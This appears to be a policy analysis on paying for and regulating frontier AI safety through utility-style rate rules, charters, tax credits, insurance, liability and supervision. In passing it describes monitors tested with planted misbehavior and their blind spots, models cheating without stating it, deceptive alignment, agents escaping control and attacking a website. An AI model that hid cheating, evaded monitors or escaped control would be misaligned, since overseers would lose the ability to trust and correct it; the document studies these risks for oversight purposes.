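AI safety may in some ways be easier to measure than a utility's reliability. Anyone with access to a model can put it in the same situation a thousand times and change one detail each time, whereas a regulator can't rerun last year's storm to see whether a better-maintained network would have stayed up. Testers can also give every developer's models the same scenarios on the same day, which avoids the differences in weather and geography that make utilities hard to compare. They can create rare situations on purpose, while an electric company has to wait for a hurricane. Gray Swan, for example, can write a scenario in which an agent has an incentive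 to disable a safety control.

An outside tester can also repeat the measurement later, as PG&E did with its old leak surveys, because a developer can keep a copy of the model. Anthropic went back through 481 million records and found out fairly well what its models had done, whereas nobody could reconstruct how many of Edison's workers had been hurt.

Testing works best on defenses. A developer that monitors its agents can plant misbehavior among their ordinary work and count how much of it the monitor catches. If inspectors plant 1,000 cases and the monitor catches 940, the miss rate is 6 percent, give or take about 1.5 points. A regulator can repeat the test every month. Similar drills could measure how fast a company can stop its agents; OpenAI puts its own time at 35 seconds from a halt order. Like Oguz Erkal and Hallowell's checks on protection against deadly hazards, these measures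 don't require waiting for accidents, and they bear on catastrophe more directly than a cheating rate does.

A regulator could probably start with these measures. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's pilot assessment of how agents inside AI companies might escape control (*Frontier Risk Report*, 2026), which shows that outsiders can get some access.

The argument doesn't cover situations that nobody thought to test. Planted misbehavior shows how well a monitor catches the tricks its testers know, but the model to worry about is one that finds tricks better than they do. Reading a model's reasoning doesn't close this gap, because AISI found that models often wrote nothing about a cheat while carrying it out. Evidence on this point is mixed. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview by a research group that has long warned about AI risk, cites a study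 in which 72 percent of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale, though the other 28 percent did not.

A large number of test runs is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A utility's 10,000 transformers mostly fail separately, so one bad unit causes one outage, but 10,000 runs of an AI model all test the same model. If a particular instruction or situation makes the model do something catastrophic, and the tests don't include it, every run will look fine. Every copy in use will then have the flaw, and all of them could encounter the same trigger in the same week.

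## How money could be attached to AI safety

Drills and planted misbehavior could give a regulator something to measure, but a payment scheme also needs a source of money. Utility commissions have one because they set utilities' revenue. No government sets AI developers' revenue, and the people who want to treat AI as a public utility mostly want this for other reasons.

### Utilities and charters

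OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he sees "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water". *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) examines this idea through the history of utility law, which has covered railroads, banks, grain elevators and blacksmiths. Most of these businesses provided a service that other businesses depended on, in a market where competition worked poorly. Sometimes one or a few firms could serve everyone most cheaply, and sometimes customers found it hard to switch. Frontier AI partly fits this description.

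Sitaraman lists fair prices, reliable service, equal treatment of similar customers and wide access among the goals of utility law, but not preventing catastrophes. A regulator with these goals might cap what a developer charges, which would protect customers from overcharging but wouldn't make the model any safer.

Ali, in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, applies similar tools mainly to cloud computing, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of the market. Ali compares cloud computing to the railroads that once carried 90 percent of American coal, whose prices the states and Congress regulated. Ali proposes requiring cloud companies to work with competitors' systems and treat customers equally, and breaking them up if necessary. These remedies would serve an economic aim by making it easier for new developers to get computing power.

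Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, is more concerned with safety. On October 1, 2026 she released a framework, not yet a bill, for a National AI Charter Act modeled on the licensing of national banks. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) sets out the terms. A company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and a smaller one would apply to a new federal authority. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years. Executives would sign safety certifications every quarter under penalty of perjury, high-risk systems would have to pass government tests before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

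Jayapal's office argues in the press release *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) that fines don't "truly deter" companies from repeating a harm. The charter's main sanction is therefore the loss of the business. Jayapal's article in The Capitol Forum, *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), adds criminal consequences for executives who commit reckless or repeated offenses. The framework raises money through charter fees and a tax on what companies earned by tracking people online, but neither depends on safety results. The published accounts don't mention any control of the prices AI companies charge.

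### What a rate case would need

Four things let a utility commission pay for results by adjusting rates, and AI developers have none of them.

ComEd's customers can't buy delivery from anyone else, so ComEd can collect a reward from them through higher rates. If a regulator let a safe AI developer add 1 percent to its prices, the developer would lose some customers to cheaper competitors. A penalty that forced an unsafe developer to cut its prices could also backfire, because the lower prices would attract more customers.

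A regulator could create a revenue limit for AI developers by giving each one a rate base, made up mostly of computing equipment. At the 9 percent return in the first section's example, a $10 billion data center would add $900 million a year to a developer's permitted revenue. The developer would then have a reason to build more data centers than it needed, as utilities have with substations, and it could use the extra capacity to train more capable models.

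**A stable product.** *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes how quickly a fixed rule about AI models can go out of date. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That month OpenAI released o1, which got much of its ability from the time it spent working on each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the threshold but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover companies, for example those that spend more than a certain amount on AI research each year. This would settle which companies are covered, but a company's safety results from last year would still be for models it has since replaced.

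An electric company can't move its wires out of Illinois, but an AI developer can move abroad, and foreign developers can sell to Americans over the internet. Weil notes in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a foreign developer would still be liable for harming people in a country with strict rules, but that country's courts may be unable to collect if the developer has few assets there. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments.

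### Tax credits, contracts and prizes

A government can also pay for safety with tax money or through its own purchases, without controlling prices. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, recommends this partly because new mandates have little political support in the United States. His proposed tax credit for safety research is modeled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which subsidized research on rare diseases. Drug companies already had plenty of money, and the credit changed what they spent it on. Arbel thinks AI developers also have the money but spend too little of it on safety. OpenAI promised its safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured at the time of the promise, but gave the team only 1 to 2 percent.

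Suppose a research director has $100 million of computing time to assign. It would be worth $110 million to the company if used to make models more capable, and $95 million if used for safety research. A 20 percent credit would add $20 million to the safety option, making it the better choice.

The main difficulty, which Arbel acknowledges, is telling safety research from ordinary research. He answers that developers already have so much reason to invest in capabilities that diverting a modest subsidy would be irrational, and he proposes audits. But a company can abuse the credit without diverting anything. If it reclassifies $300 million of research that it would have done anyway as safety research, it collects $60 million. Auditors would find this hard to catch, because much of the work that makes a model more reliable also makes it more useful.

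Arbel would also give customers a tax credit, perhaps 10 percent, for using AI systems with a safety certificate. This could influence foreign developers, just as American credits for efficient appliances led Korean manufacturers to redesign theirs. But the certificate would have to cover properties such as resistance to deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims its developer didn't intend. Nobody has a reliable test for that resistance. The credit would also make AI cheaper to use. If certified models were 10 percent less risky per task but people used them for 15 percent more tasks, total risk would rise by 3.5 percent.

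Favoring safety leaders in government purchasing costs taxpayers less, since the government buys AI anyway. Arbel would offer them priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances, simpler compliance and access to government data. He cites a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War as evidence that federal purchasing matters even to the largest developers. Simpler compliance is the weak point, because it would mean less checking of companies with good records. California made a similar concession with its wildfire certificate.

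Prizes can be cheap too. Arbel proposes a presidential medal with no cash award, modeled on the Baldrige Award for quality. He points to a federal workplace safety program whose members have injury rates about 50 percent below their industries' averages. That is weak evidence that the program improves safety, because careful employers are more likely to join and companies can under-report injuries, as Edison did. Arbel says that a laboratory can't consistently fake its way to the top of a public ranking. This is most convincing for research, where other scientists can check whether a new method for detecting deception works. Weil also supports research prizes, because a developer gains little from a discovery that every competitor can copy, but these prizes don't make developers use the discoveries.

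### Fines and subsidies

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how fines and subsidies would change the amount of safety work. In the model, one developer sells access to its AI to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The firms lose money when the AI gives bad legal advice or insults a customer. Both they and the developer can pay for extra safety training. If the firms do some of it themselves, the total amount of training is

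k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here b measures what accidents cost a firm, including fines, and λ is the price of a unit of training. A measures how strongly the firm's profit depends on its costs, and β measures how quickly accidents fall as training increases. If β is 1, the amount of training, k, is the square root of bA/λ. Doubling b through fines or halving λ through a subsidy would then raise training by 41 percent and cut accidents by 29 percent. To halve accidents, the regulator would have to quadruple b. Fines reduce the firms' profits, while subsidies raise profits but cost public money.

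The best argument for intervening is that the developer may invest too little in safety on its own, because a safer model benefits every firm that uses it and the developer recovers only part of that benefit in fees. Tsoy finds that subsidizing the developer could help, and that minimum safety standards never reduce the total amount of training. But strict standards could slow AI adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

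Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks. It covers mistakes that become steadily rarer as developers add training data, but a disaster might come from a situation missing from the data. Tsoy also assumes that audits work perfectly and that fines are large enough to enforce the rules. A judgment-proof company would not have enough money to pay such a fine after a catastrophe.

### Insurance

Insurance usually makes a company less careful, because someone else pays for the damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) examines when insurers do enough inspecting, advising and pricing to outweigh this effect. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, which did not fund the research.) Insurers work hardest when they have a few large customers whose losses could bankrupt the insurer. They also tend to do better when they specialize in one industry or when their customers own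 them (a mutual). American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers and regularly inspects power plants.

Trout compares two laws that would require AI companies to buy insurance:

| | Weaker law | Stronger law |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy it | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | A wide range, mostly small | Named catastrophes, with no exclusions |
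| Amount of cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Acceptable insurers | Any, including the developer's own subsidiary | Only highly rated insurers that the developer doesn't own by itself |

Under the weaker law, insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes where they could, and learn about the risk by waiting for claims. The stronger law would make them study the risk first, but it might leave developers without an insurer. Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that a few might cover several hundred million dollars of damage, for an annual premium of 6 to 10 percent of that amount, but that the market would probably fail beyond $500 million. Trout therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and to threaten to make the insurance industry set up a joint pool if the developers don't.

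The premium on even a $2 billion policy would give a developer little reason to maintain its safety work. If a cut in that work adds one chance in a thousand of a catastrophe each year, it adds $2 million to the insurer's expected annual claims. An insurer that knew this exactly would raise the premium by about $2 million, which would not deter a company from a cut that saves $50 million. The insurer's power to refuse cover would be a stronger incentive if the law barred uninsured developers from operating. The insurer would then be a private licensing office, which could still be useful if its engineers knew more about AI than the government's.

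Trout finds that insurers price nuclear accidents fairly well, but that the September 11, 2001 attacks and the COVID-19 business closures caught them off guard. Insurers can also save money by helping customers avoid blame instead of harm. Some cyber insurers, for example, have hired lawyers who buried damaging information. Trout favors strict liability, partly because it leaves less to gain from such tactics. Governments could also rely on insurers and never develop their own expertise.

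### Damages for warning shots

Weil wants courts to apply strict liability to frontier AI, as they do to people who use dynamite or keep tigers. Ordinary damages can't deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer, so Weil would add punitive damages when a smaller harm shows that a system could have done something far worse. For example, an AI running a drug trial might manipulate people into taking part, and some of them might suffer severe side effects. The company would compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages for the uninsurable risk that the incident revealed.

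Whether this works depends on how many such warnings come before each catastrophe. Suppose a developer's systems have one chance in a thousand each year of doing $1 trillion of harm, an average of $1 billion a year:

| Warning shots per catastrophe | Average time between them | Punitive damages needed for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | $1 billion |
| 10 | 100 years | $100 billion |

A large developer could pay $1 billion, but few companies could pay $100 billion. Weil uses the same two ratios and accepts that punitive damages probably won't prevent the worst outcomes if warnings are rare.

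The proposal's big advantage is that it charges companies for risk before a catastrophe happens and leaves the choice of precautions to the people who know the systems best. Weil contrasts it with Anthropic's position in the SB 1047 debate, that a developer should share liability if a catastrophe happens and its precautions fell short of best practice. Weil replies that best practice may not be good enough, and that nobody could sue after human extinction.

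But the most dangerous systems may give the fewest warnings. Weil himself describes a system that serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control. Courts would also have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, and a company facing $1 billion in damages would have a strong reason to settle quietly with the victims before anyone else learned what its system had done.

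### A hypothetical scheme

A regulator could avoid pricing catastrophes and pay for honest reports and finished work instead. Take an invented developer with $20 billion of yearly revenue. Since the regulator doesn't control that revenue, the developer puts down a deposit of $250 million each year, and these rules apply:

- **Safeguards.** The developer must complete five safeguards. For each one that passes inspection, it gets back $50 million with interest.
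- **Reports.** It pays $2 million for each day that an incident report is late, and $500 million for a false or concealed report.
- **Problems found.** The regulator pays $1 million to whoever first documents a serious flaw that inspectors can reproduce.
- **Incident counts.** A low number of incidents earns nothing, and the developer pays nothing for an incident it reports on time.
- **Release.** A separate office can stop the release or internal use of a model, whatever the developer has paid or earned.

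One year might go like this:

| Event | Payment |
|---|---|
| Four safeguards pass | $0 (the regulator returns $200 million) |
| The monitoring system catches 88 percent of planted misbehavior, below the required 95 percent | −$50 million |
| The developer reports three incidents on time | $0 |
| It reports a fourth incident ten days late | −$20 million |
| Its staff document eight serious flaws | +$8 million |
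| Total | −$62 million |

The reporting penalties are a response to what happened at Edison and PG&E. If hiding an incident saves the developer $50 million in lost business, a $500 million fine deters it as long as the chance of discovery is above 10 percent. The regulator would count the days from when evidence of the incident first appeared in the company's records. California's SB 53 counts from discovery instead, which gives companies a reason not to look for incidents.

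This rule could also discourage companies from searching their old records, because a company that found a seven-month-old incident would owe about $420 million. The regulator would therefore have to cap the late fee, perhaps at $20 million, for incidents the company finds and reports itself. A developer could still keep fewer records, so complete logs should be one of the five safeguards. It could also report thousands of trivial incidents and hope that inspectors miss the serious one.

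**Payment for problems found** reverses PG&E's bonuses for finding fewer leaks, but it also rewards developers for building models carelessly. At $1 million per serious flaw, a careless developer whose models have 30 could earn $30 million, while a careful one whose models have 5 could earn $5 million. The regulator could limit each developer to $10 million a year for flaws in its own models and pay outside researchers in full. Developers and researchers might also split one flaw into ten, or look only for the kinds that are easy to find, like the utility that earned its energy-saving rewards from showerheads. Paying once for each underlying cause would reduce the splitting but not the focus on easy flaws.

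**The safeguards deposit** is meant to discourage developers from skipping safety work, and resembles Ofgem's practice of taking back money for jobs a network company didn't do. Inspectors would test each safeguard instead of reading a plan. Suppose a monitoring system costs $30 million a year to run properly, and the developer loses a $50 million deposit if inspectors find the system inadequate. If they have an 80 percent chance of noticing, skipping the work costs the developer an average of $40 million, which is more than it saves. If the chance is only 50 percent, the average cost is $25 million, and the developer saves money by skipping the work.

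A developer could try to train its monitor on the inspectors' past cases, so the inspectors would need new cases every time. The developer could also lobby for a list of precautions that are easy to meet. Even an honest developer might take staff away from precautions that aren't on the list, which is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described with teachers and test scores.

The rule on incident counts responds to Edison's false injury records. Edison's staff bonuses also discouraged reporting, so besides removing the reward, the regulator would have to forbid bonuses based on incident counts inside the company. The regulator couldn't stop customers and investors from preferring the developer with the fewest known incidents.

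**The power to stop a release** is needed because the payments are far too small to deter a developer from risking a catastrophe. Without it, a developer with a model worth billions could treat the $250 million deposit as a cost of doing business. The separate office also keeps release decisions away from the people who assess payments, which partly answers the NRC's objection to tying money to its ratings.

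Staff at an AI developer would still have a strong reason to hide bad test results from that office. If delaying a model would cost the company $1 billion and the chance of discovery is 20 percent, the fine for a false report would have to exceed $5 billion to deter one. Prison may be a more practical deterrent, and Jayapal's quarterly certifications under penalty of perjury would suit that purpose.

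A developer could also try to keep its models outside the office's authority. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies may design models to fall just below a regulatory threshold, and a company might call a new model an update. The rule has to cover internal use because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in OpenAI's own tests.

### Supervision without payments

Every payment in this scheme depends on capable inspectors, and a government that had them could let them supervise the companies instead. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues for giving officials the power to demand information and wide discretion over what to do with it. The paper accepts that discretion is risky, and would allow supervision only if no other kind of regulation would work, the aim is important enough to justify the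 risk, and supervision could achieve it. It concludes that frontier AI meets all three conditions.

Google has proposed that the AI industry fund an organization under federal oversight, like the bodies that set rules for American stockbrokers and for the reliability of the electric grid, according to New Project Media's *Google white paper outlines regulatory path for AI energy infrastructure*. The organization would set safety standards and check the most advanced models before their release in the United States. Until the standards matured, independent auditors would check each year whether developers had followed their own procedures. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have introduced a narrower bill that would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill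 introduced in House*.

Supervisors can respond to things that no rule anticipated. Few people writing a payment formula in 2025 would have thought to cover a secret message board for AI agents, but a supervisor who learned of it could demand changes the same day. Payments are also slow. Ofgem's assessment of the RIIO-1 asset targets and California's case against Edison each took years, and an AI developer would replace its models many times in that period.

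The case for adding payments to supervision is that a supervisor whose main penalty is a shutdown may hesitate to use it, especially against a company that millions of people rely on. A $20 million fine for a late report is easier to impose. But supervisors can be given the power to fine without also requiring a deposit or offering rewards for finding flaws, so the full scheme adds less than it may seem. The rewards are probably the more useful addition, because people outside the company would otherwise have little reason to look for flaws. Supervision also has weaknesses, including that most of the expertise is inside the companies and that officials may come to share the companies' views.

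### What the controls would cost

New controls could also delay useful products. Weil argues that limited liability and detailed rules together have almost entirely stifled nuclear power in the United States, although it is much safer than coal or gas. If so, rules meant to protect the public have probably caused deaths by keeping dirtier plants in use. Deaths could also result if a regulator held back an AI model that would have sped up medical research.

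Suppose delaying a release for a month costs the developer and its customers $2 billion, and the catastrophe it might prevent would do $1 trillion of harm. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by at least 0.2 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change that small for a new model, so people who agree about the costs can still disagree about whether to delay the release.

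Fixed costs also favor large companies. Five safeguards at $30 million each would cost the developer in the example 0.75 percent of its revenue, but a company with revenue of $100 million could not afford them. Trout warns that if the law let developers insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, the largest could do so easily and the others might find no insurer. Jayapal wants charters to break the hold of the biggest technology companies, but a company that needs a vote in Congress to stay in business would benefit from having many lobbyists. The industry-funded regulator that Google proposes could come to rely on the largest developers for both money and expertise.

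A regulator could exempt small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that developing a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that only five to ten American companies do it, so for now an exemption would leave out few dangerous models. It would leave out more of them as training became cheaper.

States may not be allowed to try any of this. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reports that the broader draft Obernolte and Trahan published in June would override some state laws, and that the White House has been skeptical of strict requirements on companies.
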